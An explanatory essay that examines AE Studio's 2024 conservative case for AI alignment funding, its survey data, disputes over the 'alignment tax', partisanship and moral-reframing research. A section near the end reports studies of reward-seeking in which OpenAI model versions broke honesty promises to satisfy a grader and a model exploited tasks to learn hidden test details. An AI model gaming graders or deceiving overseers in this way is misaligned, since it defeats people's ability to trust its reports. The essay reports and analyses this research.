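# The Conservative Case for AI Alignment: AE Studio's 2024 Proposal and Its Critics

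## What AE Studio proposed and why

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Such a system might pursue an unintended goal, and people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. Researchers use the term existential risk for the worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an equally capable unaligned one. A higher tax makes developers more tempted to skip alignment.

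In November 2024 Donald Trump won back the presidency and Republicans won both houses of Congress. Soon afterwards, Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and Philip Gubbins (who posts as phgubbins) published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. All three worked for AE Studio, a software company that Rosenblatt runs. The post was out by 17 November, when Larks (2024) shared it in a linkpost with the same title. The three had spent months pitching AI risk to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won, and they wanted others to do the same. They assumed that the new government would hold power during "a critical period for AGI development", which is a weaker claim than that AGI itself would arrive before Trump left office.

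Rosenblatt started AE Studio in 2016 as a consultancy that builds software for paying clients. By AE Studio's account, it then turned to brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine, in the hope that people with enhanced minds could solve alignment. As language models improved, the company concluded that the interfaces would probably come too late. In December 2023, *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023) set out the company's new plan to pursue "neglected approaches", its name for unconventional alignment research that few others fund. One example is an attempt to build into AI the brain mechanisms that produce empathy in people. Another would train AI on signals taken directly from the human brain.

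The company gives each of these ideas only a small chance of success and relies on having many of them. As a hypothetical example, if fifty independent ideas each had a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. At 0.02% each, it would be about 1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and ideas that share a mistaken assumption will fail together.

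### The survey behind the post

The authors justified writing about Republicans on LessWrong with a statistic. More than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists whom AE Studio had surveyed earlier in 2024 did not identify as conservative. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.)

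The number comes from two surveys. In *Survey for alignment researchers!* AE Studio promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for every researcher who filled in the form. When a reader asked who counted as a researcher, the company encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part. It later narrowed eligibility to alignment researchers living on grants and effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gives sample sizes of about 125 and 250, and reports that nearly all respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

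| Political identity | Alignment researchers (about 125) | Effective altruists (about 250) | Both samples (about 375) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive to some extent | about 55% | about 80% | about 72% |
| Conservative | 4 people (3%) | 2 people (1%) | 6 people (1.6%) |
| Anything else | about 42% | about 19% | about 27% |

AE Studio reported the number of conservatives and the percentage of progressives in each sample; the other figures are calculated from these. The claim that "more than 98%" were not conservative is true of the two samples combined, but the share among alignment researchers alone is just under 97%. "Not conservative" also doesn't mean "on the left", since about two-fifths of the alignment researchers were neither progressive nor conservative. AE Studio describes this group only as having a diversity of views, with many written-in answers that it grouped under "Other".

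Volunteers who answer a forum post may not resemble the field. One commenter guessed that the respondents were more junior than the label "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of that sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a commenter with data from a much larger survey of the movement disputed AE Studio's findings about members' favourite causes. These objections have little bearing on the political result, because the survey would have had to miss a great many conservatives for the figure of six in 375 to be misleading. Readers can download the anonymised answers from the *alignment survey dashboard*.

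In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) were already worried in May about the political imbalance in alignment research. They compared it with the shortage of conservatives in universities and thought it would matter more as the field took up policy advocacy.

Two other results from the same survey seem at odds with the November post. More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Both groups also scored low on traditionalism, a scale that measures respect for authority and community norms. AE Studio found this unsurprising, since worrying about rogue AI might be "the epitome of 'untraditional' ethics". Six months later Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins called the same worry conservative "in the most fundamental sense". The two remarks are compatible, because an aim can be conservative even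 if few conservatives have taken it up. But the three were offering Republicans an interpretation of alignment that most people in the field would not have given.

### The argument

The authors reason that conservatives want to preserve and build on what a civilisation has achieved, and that alignment research aims to keep a powerful technology from destroying those achievements or the values behind them. Their model is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s who insisted on "thinking the unthinkable", by which he meant analysing what a thermonuclear war and its aftermath would actually be like. The claim about conservative values is hard to dispute. One commenter, a severe sceptic of AI doom who had been voting for conservatives, called it "completely true" but added that conservatives generally think such a catastrophe incredibly unlikely. So a lawmaker who shares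 the aim of preservation still has to be convinced that the danger is real.

AE Studio then tries to answer the usual conservative objection that safety means regulation and delay. It argues that alignment requires neither slower progress nor an end to open-source release, the practice of publishing a model so that anyone can run and modify it. On open source, it cites the blogger Beren, who thought such releases very unlikely to do net harm as long as open models do not themselves push the frontier of capability. On speed, it argues that alignment research may make systems more useful, in which case funding it would also support American technological leadership. AE Studio calls this a negative alignment tax, meaning that a technique makes a system more capable, so developers adopt it out of self-interest. It expects a Republican government to refuse any significant positive alignment tax,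 and it concedes that many of its ideas are "significantly more plausible" if techniques with a negative tax turn up. Much of the proposal therefore depends on whether such techniques can be found, which was an open question when it was written.

AE Studio's argument that Republicans in particular could do this well comes from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, Ball criticised the Biden administration for what the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein calls "everything-bagel" liberalism, the habit of loading one policy with many unrelated causes. A party without that habit could concentrate on the narrow technical problem. Ball called this an opportunity and said he was not predicting it. Berg, Rosenblatt and Gubbins go a little further and say that their own meetings with Republicans "definitely" support the view.

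AE Studio also saw encouraging signs around Trump, though it warned that the people involved were "extremely high-variance characters". Trump had described "super duper AI" as both plausible and frightening. Ivanka Trump had started a website about AI and endorsed *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecasts AGI within a few years. Elon Musk, who had warned about the dangers of AI for a decade, would have influence in the new administration.

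Trump's remarks are weaker evidence of concern about alignment than *The Conservative Case for AI Alignment* suggests. In February 2024, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", as The Hill recounts in *Trump says one of his speeches was ‘rewritten with AI’*. In June, on YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast, he found AI "alarming" but also praised how beautifully it wrote. From that conversation, TIME (2024) highlighted the danger that deepfakes, meaning fabricated video or audio of real people, could set off a nuclear war. A lawmaker could sincerely fear what people might do with AI without ever having considered that an AI system might escape human control. The paper partly acknowledges this when it says that Trump's comments do not "exactly reflect deep knowledge of alignment".

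The last part of the case concerns China. Republicans would want America to reach AGI first, and the authors accept that. But they argue that an uncontrolled AGI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one, so winning has to mean being first to an AGI that stays under American control. They add that China's leader, Xi Jinping, seems to take the danger seriously, because he has said that AI will decide "the fate of all mankind" and must remain controllable. They take anything the Chinese Communist Party puts out with "a few grains of salt."

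AE Studio concludes that America should lead aggressively on both capability and safety, arguing that authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation. If Xi really is worried, one could instead conclude that the two countries should negotiate. One reader responded with a dialogue about two drivers playing chicken, each confident of turning in time and each with a reason to wait a little longer. Another reader, who liked AE Studio's outreach, pointed out that Ronald Reagan had signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, so a Republican president could be tough on China and still make a deal.

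### What they told lawmakers

The authors had met representatives on the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks. By their account, they consistently began by explaining that developers do not fully understand what happens inside their own models, and that performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. This regularly produced what they call "oh shit" moments. They then gave examples of weak security at the major AI laboratories and of Chinese theft of intellectual property, which made the matter urgent.

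At that stage, AE Studio didn't propose anything. It wanted policymakers to "feel the AGI" first, because people needed time to absorb the idea before they would act on it. Once they had, lawmakers and staff began to suggest remedies themselves, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, or work with the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. One commenter thought this approach was psychologically sound, because people tend to reject an argument when they dislike the only remedy proposed.

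AE Studio cared as much about who delivers the message as about the order. The authors say they did well when they came as "authentically in-group", and they ask for "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to take up the work. They tell readers to build relationships on shared values and not to feign allegiance. This advice is demanding, since only six people in a sample of 375 were conservatives. Most LessWrong readers could not have followed it themselves, but they could have helped to find and brief someone else. One commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that any mention of party or ideology would polarise the subject.

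All the evidence that the method works comes from the people who used it. They do not give names, the number of meetings, or how many of the people they met were unmoved. They also have no comparison group, such as Republicans who heard the same briefing without the conservative framing, or Democrats who heard any version of it. An hour of clear explanation about AI might startle a congressional aide of any party, in which case the framing was unnecessary. Officials can also sound alarmed in a private meeting or float an idea for spending without committing to anything.

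AE Studio's claims are fairly modest. It describes itself as new to policy and reports "hints of progress". When a commenter asked how many ordinary conservatives it had spoken to, it replied that the effort was aimed at policymakers and thinkers in Washington, who are not typical conservatives. Its account is good evidence that some Republican officials would listen to this case at the end of 2024, but it doesn't show how many would or what persuaded them.

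### The request, and who would benefit

When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, AE Studio proposed a joint public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would pay for fundamental research and a wide range of neglected approaches, on the understanding that a few successes would justify many failures. AE Studio did not name a sum, but said that federal funding for many alignment research agendas could be among the most valuable things the government might do in the short term, and that the company would much prefer this to restrictive regulation.

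The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes alignment research look more mature than it is. The project's physicists had a working theory of nuclear fission before the heavy spending began, whereas AE Studio describes alignment as probably still "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers have yet to agree on the basic terms of the problem. That is a reason to try many ideas at once, but it also makes it hard to say what a very large budget would buy. A sympathetic commenter raised the more practical worry that governments often redirect programmes, and that an official who cared more about beating China could turn an alignment project into one that mainly made AI more powerful.

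AE Studio could itself receive some of the proposed funding. In a footnote, the authors say they were at first reluctant to promote neglected approaches in Washington because "it happens to be exactly what we are doing at AE Studio". Others advised them to be more direct, and they report that the idea then "resonated surprisingly well with conservatives", particularly when they linked it to economic competitiveness.

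They deserve credit for disclosing this. AE Studio had already included lobbying the government to fund alignment research directly in its December 2023 list of ten neglected approaches, when Joe Biden was president and about a year before Trump's victory. It wanted alignment organisations to be ready to handle perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much investment, but warned that a naive attempt at lobbying could do serious harm to AI safety policy. In 2024 it added a way of presenting the request for public money to Republicans. It is therefore unlikely to have chosen the remedy to suit conservative principles, though the remedy could still suit them.

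*AE and AI Alignment* stresses that AE Studio has a profitable consulting business and so no financial incentive to hurry AGI along. This distinguishes the company from the laboratories that sell AI models, but it does not make the company neutral about research grants. Lawmakers who heard only its pitch would also have needed to know two findings from the survey. The alignment researchers surveyed were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, the category into which AE Studio thought its own neglected approaches would probably fall. They also doubted that existing work was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, which AE Studio took as a reason to fund something different.

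In a 2026 job advertisement, *alignment scientist engineer*, AE Studio said it had 160 staff, 25 of them in research, and had founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, to expand its alignment work with help from other philanthropies. By November 2026 it was also advertising that three procurement marketplaces, run by the Pentagon's AI office and the research agencies DARPA and IARPA, had assessed its work as "Awardable", which makes it eligible for government contracts.

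## Can alignment be sold as costing nothing?

AE Studio promised Republicans that AI could be made safer without slowing its development. It expected the new administration to refuse any large alignment tax, so it needed evidence that the tax could be zero or negative.

AE Studio's best evidence that alignment can make AI more capable is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. In September 2024, two months before the conservative pitch, AE Studio argued that RLHF began as a safety technique and spread because it made products better. GPT-4, for example, was both safer and far more useful than the raw model it was built from. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade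 Engineering” of AI*, repeated the argument for a Washington audience and quoted a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic: "our alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large models". Rosenblatt compared aligned AI to the F-16, a light fighter that military leaders at first thought impractical. Air forces around the world later bought it because it fought better, whatever they thought of its designers' theories.

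AE Studio is right that laboratories adopted RLHF for commercial reasons. But RLHF teaches a raw text predictor both to answer questions helpfully and to decline dangerous requests. Customers pay for the helpfulness and often complain about the refusals. A developer who told the human judges to reward only helpfulness might well have a more popular product. AE Studio also conceded in September 2024 that RLHF, its best example of safety that pays for itself, is an imperfect alignment technique that probably won't scale to much more capable systems.

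### The ten examples

Rosenblatt listed ten recent papers as evidence that alignment can be a competitive advantage and that RLHF was not the only example. Five of the ten summaries report that models got more answers right in subjects such as mathematics and planning. None mentions an AI that resists correction or evades its overseers. The original papers vary considerably in how well they support the argument.

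*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to what AE Studio needs. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite a larger model's answers to be more helpful and less harmful, and attached it to eleven chatbots, including GPT-4. With the mid-sized version of the small model, harmlessness rose by 23.8% on average. The gain in helpfulness is given as 68.9% in the abstract but 21.9% in the results section, because the two figures average different tests. The higher figure is the average of the gains for empathy in conversation (82.5%) and on a dialogue-summarising test (55.2%), while the lower one averages the gains in helpfulness on two sets of questions about harmful subjects (27.6% and 16.1%).

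Either figure is a real improvement in both safety and usefulness. But when Ji and colleagues applied the method to chatbots that already had safety training, the main benefit was to make overcautious answers more helpful. Part of the gain therefore restored helpfulness that earlier safety training had removed. Even then, the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chatbots became 6.6% less helpful on one test. Running a second model on top of the first also takes extra computing power for every question.

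*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) is further from safety. Developers usually train a model to imitate good answers. This paper instead gave models 50,000 answers of mixed quality and trained them to reproduce GPT-4o's criticisms of those answers. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the three models trained this way scored on average 3.5, 6.7 and 10.4 percentage points higher than their best imitation-trained versions. The training also took little computing time. One model scored 50.2% across five benchmarks after 8 hours of processor time, while a rival scored 50.9% after 1,152 hours.

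These are impressive gains in mathematical accuracy. Rosenblatt counts them as a benefit of alignment because the models learn from critical feedback. But a model can use its skill at spotting mistakes to pursue any goal, including a bad one. If every method that makes a model more accurate counts as alignment, alignment improves capability by definition, and the lawmaker has learned nothing about whether controlling dangerous AI will require large sacrifices.

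Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured a positive alignment tax in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained a small open model with RLHF and tested which abilities it lost. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. The best remedy they found was to take a weighted average of the model's weights from before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ), using (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ for some α between 0 and 1. This preserved more of the old abilities for a given reward than nearly all the other methods they tried. When they averaged only the lower layers of the network, both the reward and the old abilities improved. Generally, though, methods that preserved old abilities also lowered the reward. Rosenblatt accurately describes the result as "minimal loss", which means that the tax is small but not zero.

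Rosenblatt acknowledges that "no one claims every alignment technique will yield a 'negative tax'" and says that the evidence undermines the assumption that safety is always a drain. The ten papers support that much. But in the same essay he offers policymakers a much stronger message, that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". Nobody can yet add up the costs to check that claim, because nobody knows everything that alignment requires.

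### Some research and enough research

In the longest critical comment on *Making a conservative case for alignment*, the writer approved of talking to Republicans and exploring neglected approaches, but objected that AE Studio had shown only that some alignment research also improves capability. To justify the pitch, the commenter argued, AE Studio would have to show that this is true of enough research to keep very capable AI under control, and that people would probably finish that research before a catastrophe. The commenter thought this broader claim was almost certainly false and invited AE Studio to state a version that it considered even 5% likely.

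Suppose that controlling an AGI requires solving ten problems, and that work on nine of them also improves products. Companies will solve those nine without encouragement, but they may neglect the tenth, which would leave the AGI uncontrolled.

The commenter also distinguished between being able to behave well and being disposed to. Rosenblatt suggests that for sufficiently advanced AI, reliably aligned behaviour "may be just another capability". This is plausible for today's models, which often do the wrong thing because they misunderstand a request or can't carry it out. Making them more competent fixes both problems. A superintelligent system would understand what people wanted, but that wouldn't guarantee that it acted accordingly, just as training in accountancy doesn't guarantee that an accountant keeps honest books. If the commenter is right, the overlap between safety and usefulness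 is greatest in weak systems and may disappear in dangerous ones.

Like AE Studio, the alignment researcher Jan Leike thought that competitive markets demand low alignment taxes. But in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he expected current techniques to stop working at some level of capability, in which case reducing their tax would not lower the tax on aligning later models.

AE Studio's statement that alignment "doesn't require slowing progress" can mean that a government can fund research without restricting anyone, which is true. It can also mean that safety will keep up with capability if nobody slows down, and the commenter saw no valid argument for that. The commenter thought it highly likely that the most advanced AI would need both a slowdown and serious regulation. Because nobody understands the risks precisely, governments would probably have to choose between rules that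 were too strict and dangerously lax ones. Lawmakers who had been told they could avoid this choice would be badly prepared to make it.

AE Studio had itself been more cautious in September 2024, when it wrote that pressing ahead with capabilities would be unwise while robust techniques with a negative alignment tax did not exist in practice. The briefing for Republicans should have included this warning, especially since most alignment researchers in AE Studio's own survey favoured a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

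The commenter also offered a bet, at odds of at least ten to one, that Republicans would come to tolerate a significant alignment tax before research achieved a negative tax for systems that could cause a catastrophe on their own. "Republicans are more flexible than reality", the commenter wrote, but wasn't sure how to settle the technical half of the bet. AE Studio had treated what politicians would accept as fixed and hoped the technology would fit within those limits. The commenter expected a sufficiently frightening risk to change the politicians' minds, and so wanted to tell them early that alignment may carry a tax.

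### Whether a tax can be negative

Some of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "alignment tax". LessWrong's reference page *alignment tax* gives "No Tax" as the best case, and the critical commenter's definition makes that a strict limit. That definition compares the cheapest aligned system of a given ability with the cheapest system of any kind with the same ability. Every aligned system is also a system, so the cheapest aligned one can't cost less than the cheapest of all, and the tax can't fall below zero.

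AE Studio meant the effect of a developer adopting a particular technique. The invented figures below show how that technique can save money without producing a negative tax in the commenter's sense.

| Situation | Cheapest system of any kind | Cheapest aligned system | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technique | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| A new alignment technique cuts costs | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| A rival copies the savings and drops the safety | 75 | 80 | 5 |

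In the second row, a developer gets the same ability for 80 instead of 100, so performance per dollar rises by a quarter. AE Studio would call this a negative tax and the commenter would call it a tax of zero, but they agree about the facts. When readers raised similar objections in September 2024, AE Studio replied that the argument risked becoming a "definitions dispute". Its real claim was that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities, so even a greedy company would use them.

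That answer deals with the second row but not the third. A company that cares only about performance will look for a way to keep the benefits and discard the safety. AE Studio therefore needs techniques whose benefits can't be separated from their safety. It thought such techniques probably existed and offered RLHF as the best current example, although developers can change what the human judges reward.

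Technical papers often use a simpler measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model whose score rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3. Negative taxes are possible by this measure, but a developer can't tell from the result whether the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere.

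Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, worked out mathematically when safety and capability can rise together. Young treats each as a direction in the space of a model's internal states, with an angle α between them, and treats training as a push of limited size B. For a change in capability ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

If B is 1 and the angle is 60°, a push that leaves capability unchanged can add up to 0.87 to safety, and one that raises capability by 0.5 can add a full 1. If the angle is 120°, the same rise in capability lowers the maximum safety gain from 0.87 to 0.5. The formula is therefore consistent with both AE Studio's hope and its opposite, depending on how real models represent safety and capability. It also assumes that straight lines describe those representations well. Young's main example of a safety direction is a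 model's tendency to refuse requests, and measuring that would not show whether a much more capable system would let people switch it off.

### What commercial training does

Research from 2026 partly supports AE Studio's position on how alignment affects a model's abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to improve alignment by adding synthetic text to a model's original training data, with only a "marginal effect" on its general abilities. Other researchers still find a trade-off, particularly in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which safety training damaged a model's reasoning. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) still treats that damage as a problem and proposes a training method meant to avoid it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey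 of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that a loss is unavoidable, which leaves the size of any loss to be measured for each method.

A low cost of alignment would matter less if training for performance made models less aligned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that it can. They studied whether a model does what its developers and users want or what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward. The two are hard to tell apart because a model that only seeks reward still behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

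The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training copies of the same model on invented documents to change what each copy believed. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

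These versions were trained for capability, with no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the finished product would behave. It does undermine the idea that making AI more useful will automatically make it more aligned. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that standard alignment training will reliably remove the problem, since a competent reward-seeker can score as well as an aligned model. A company could adopt an alignment technique and see its test results improve without being able to tell from them whether the model's aims had changed.

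AE Studio could reply that companies have a commercial reason to fix software that cheats, because customers dislike it. That is true of cheating that customers notice. But Højmark and colleagues also report that METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting its tasks to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Commercial pressure had not removed this fault, even though outside testers could find it.

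### A Manhattan Project and a race

The negative tax is also a problem for the large public programme that AE Studio wanted. A commenter had worried that officials might turn a Manhattan Project for safety into one for capability. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a capability programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project shows how such a programme's purpose can change. It began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and it continued after Germany had surrendered.

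If the best alignment research makes AI more powerful, it is hard to tell when a safety programme has changed its purpose, because managers could point to more capable models as proof of success. Rosenblatt proposed that computing centres on federal land should reserve part of their capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D". That condition would make it easier to win support for the policy, but it would favour projects that companies already had a reason to pursue and exclude safety work that required trade-offs.

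Public money would add most where alignment is unprofitable. AE Studio's best answer is that companies also neglect research that is too unconventional or uncertain, even if a few of the ideas would eventually make money. Rosenblatt pointed to DARPA as a model for funding such research. This is a good argument for funding risky research, and it applies equally to research that turns out to have a positive alignment tax.

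Talk of a race with China makes it more dangerous to be wrong about the alignment tax. Suppose an American laboratory is twelve months ahead of its Chinese rival and needs six months to make its system safe. It can take the six months and still be ahead. But if talk of a race leads China to spend more and the gap shrinks to three months, the laboratory would lose its lead by taking the same six months. One commenter on the November post argued that China had shown no interest in racing and that American hawks were creating the race themselves. Another thought that Republicans' hostility to China would make them less willing than Democrats to end an AI arms race.

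AE Studio assumed that Republicans would talk about a race regardless of advice. If that was right, its own talk of a race probably added little to the danger. Neither AE Studio nor the commenters offered evidence on whether such talk changes how fast either country builds AI. But a lawmaker could easily remember the race and forget AE Studio's condition that the winner must keep its AGI under control, particularly after hearing that safety would not slow America down.

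## Does arguing in one party's terms persuade or polarise?

Even an accurate pitch to Republicans could do harm if it led Democrats to treat AI safety as a Republican cause. Readers of *Making a conservative case for alignment* disagreed about how likely that was.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, liked the approach. In *AI #91*, published a few days after the post, he called it "super doable" to present alignment in a way that Republicans could support. He thought the subject need not become partisan, and that if it did, either party could end up as the more cautious one. He saw the advocates themselves as an obstacle, because almost all of them find some conservative positions abhorrent and won't compromise on those. He wanted more people willing to go into conservative circles.

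Other commenters worried about what would happen if nobody tried to appeal to conservatives. One argued that AI safety was already partisan because the field had so few conservatives, and that leaving it that way would turn it into a "political football" like climate change. Another expected Democrats to take up AI safety by default and suggested putting existential risk "on the conservative side" for the next four years. Under this plan, liberals would keep worrying about biased systems and artists' livelihoods, conservatives would worry about extinction and their way of life, and both would want AI under control. But the parties could just as easily compete for attention and money, each treating the other's concern as a distraction.

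### The case against naming a party

The commenter who objected to AE Studio's whole approach wanted advocates to avoid "any mention, literally at all, of ideology or party", including the word "conservative" in the post's title. An argument that works on conservatives because of their politics will almost unavoidably put off some liberals because of theirs. If the argument doesn't depend on anything conservative, advocates can make it without mentioning politics.

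The commenter also thought the damage would be nearly impossible to undo, because correcting a partisan impression means talking about ideology again, which reinforces it. They argued that careful wording doesn't help, since nuance disappears once an argument is public, as it did in the dispute over Covid masks. They concluded that advocates should take good apolitical arguments to whoever holds power.

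AE Studio replied that the insect was "already a bit stuck". It said the left had been attaching progressive social causes to AI safety, and the right was coming to see the subject as "woke BS stifling rapid innovation". Few people had explained why conservatives should care about the danger, so AE Studio was trying to do so. As evidence of the divide, the post mentions a letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures that five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. AE Studio suspected that both parties would have supported the letter six to eight months earlier. One letter and a suspicion don't establish a trend, and even if the trend is real, a second partisan message might not reverse it.

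The commenter's dilemma leaves out arguments that matter a great deal to one side and are harmless to the other. The argument that America must keep control of its own AGI, for example, need not offend a Democrat. But AE Studio also contrasted its proposal with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke", and it contrasted Trump's fear of AI with Kamala Harris's "DEI-flavored" remarks (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Those lines don't help explain alignment to a conservative, and they give a Democrat a reason to think alignment belongs to the other side.

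### What conservatives hear in "alignment"

One commenter, a sceptic of AI doom who had been voting for conservatives, expected AE Studio's approach to be somewhat persuasive. Apart from doubts about the danger, the commenter saw the word "alignment" as the main difficulty. The commenter said many on the right take it to mean aligning AI with the "very leftist companies" that make it rather than with its user, and asked, "Why should a conservative favor alignment which is aligning it against them?" The commenter didn't bother asking chatbots about many subjects, expecting left-wing rhetoric, and considered this a failure of alignment that the field ignored.

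The complaint shows that the usual definition of alignment is ambiguous about whose intentions should count. A chatbot that lectures its user may be doing what its developer intended but not what the user intended. Calling alignment conservative doesn't resolve this, so a lawmaker would need to hear early on that the research is about keeping control of very capable systems. AE Studio called the comment a good distillation of the main bottlenecks.

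Another reader pointed out that the post never mentions Christianity and suspected that AE Studio misunderstood the typical conservative. AE Studio replied that it was addressing policymakers. That is reasonable for a private briefing, but elected policymakers eventually have to explain themselves to voters.

In a long side-thread, commenters discussed why so few conservatives join the field. Some blamed LessWrong's early hostility to religion, and others blamed its norms about transgender people's pronouns. They also disputed whether those norms were a condition of membership or only a custom in some of the community's social circles.

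### Experiments on moral reframing

Psychologists call arguing from values the audience already holds "moral reframing", even if the speaker's own reasons differ. Much of the research relies on a theory that sorts moral concerns into five "foundations". Liberals mainly stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested moral reframing in a series of experiments and found that people rarely do it unprompted (Stanford News, 2015). When they asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, 74% appealed to liberal values and only 9% to conservative ones. About a third contradicted conservative values. Willer concluded that morality often divides people but can also bring them together.

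They then tested their own tailored arguments. In one experiment, 261 university alumni read either a fairness argument for same-sex marriage, one describing gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans, or an article about the history of skiing. On a five-point scale, conservatives' support for same-sex marriage was 0.58 points higher among those who read the patriotic argument than among those who read the fairness argument, and 0.52 points higher than among those who read about skiing. In another experiment, an argument that uninsured people spread disease raised conservatives' support for President Obama's health care law by 0.38 points compared with a fairness argument. The method also worked on liberals, whose support for military spending was 0.52 points higher when they read that the armed forces help poor people advance than when they read about national strength and unity.

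These are large effects for a few minutes' reading, but the "conservatives" were not very conservative. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effects for people one standard deviation to the right of their average participant. In the same-sex marriage experiment, that was about 4.9 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. A Republican member of Congress may be much harder to persuade.

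Later results are less consistent. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* covers two studies of messages about the main 2016 candidates. In the second, the test of whether an argument's effect depended on the reader's politics was nonsignificant for two of the three measures and marginal for the third.

Two experiments with 4,138 people had better results. A presidential candidate with a left-wing economic programme won more support by speaking of patriotism, family and tradition than by speaking of equality and social justice. The extra support came from conservatives and moderates, and Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, note that the candidate did not lose support among liberals. A message can therefore win support on one side without losing it on the other, at least when it doesn't attack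 anyone.

Jansson and Strimling's own experiment gives some support to the commenter who wanted apolitical arguments. They asked 375 people for their opinions on nine moral issues before and after they read short arguments. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity persuaded only conservatives, but arguments from care and fairness persuaded both sides. A warning that AI could kill everyone is an argument from care. If the finding carries over to AI, the plain warning should work on conservatives too, and AE Studio's framing would be useful for some audiences but not necessary.

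Research on climate messages suggests that any effect will be small. Across 76 experiments with about 76,000 Americans, attempts to change attitudes to climate change shifted those attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect did not differ reliably by type of intervention or by participants' political affiliation.

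### The effect of a party label

A partisan cue is a signal that a position belongs to one party, which leads people to accept or reject it for that reason. In experiments from 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a harsh welfare policy. Without a party label, they judged the policy by its content. When told which party supported it, they tended to follow their own party, even if that meant liberals backing the harsh policy or conservatives the generous one.

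Moral reframing may also draw on group loyalty. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites earlier evidence that reframed messages persuade partly because they fit the reader's values and partly because the reader thinks they come from the in-group. AE Studio approached Republicans as one of their own, so its success may have owed as much to that shared identity as to its argument about preserving civilisation. Democrats who heard the same message could distrust it because it seemed to come from the other side.

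In most of these experiments, people read a message once and nobody from the other party answered it. Those conditions are much closer to a private briefing in a congressional office than to a public campaign. The evidence is therefore fairly favourable to AE Studio's meetings, but it is of little use in judging the danger that worried the commenter, who was objecting to a public document.

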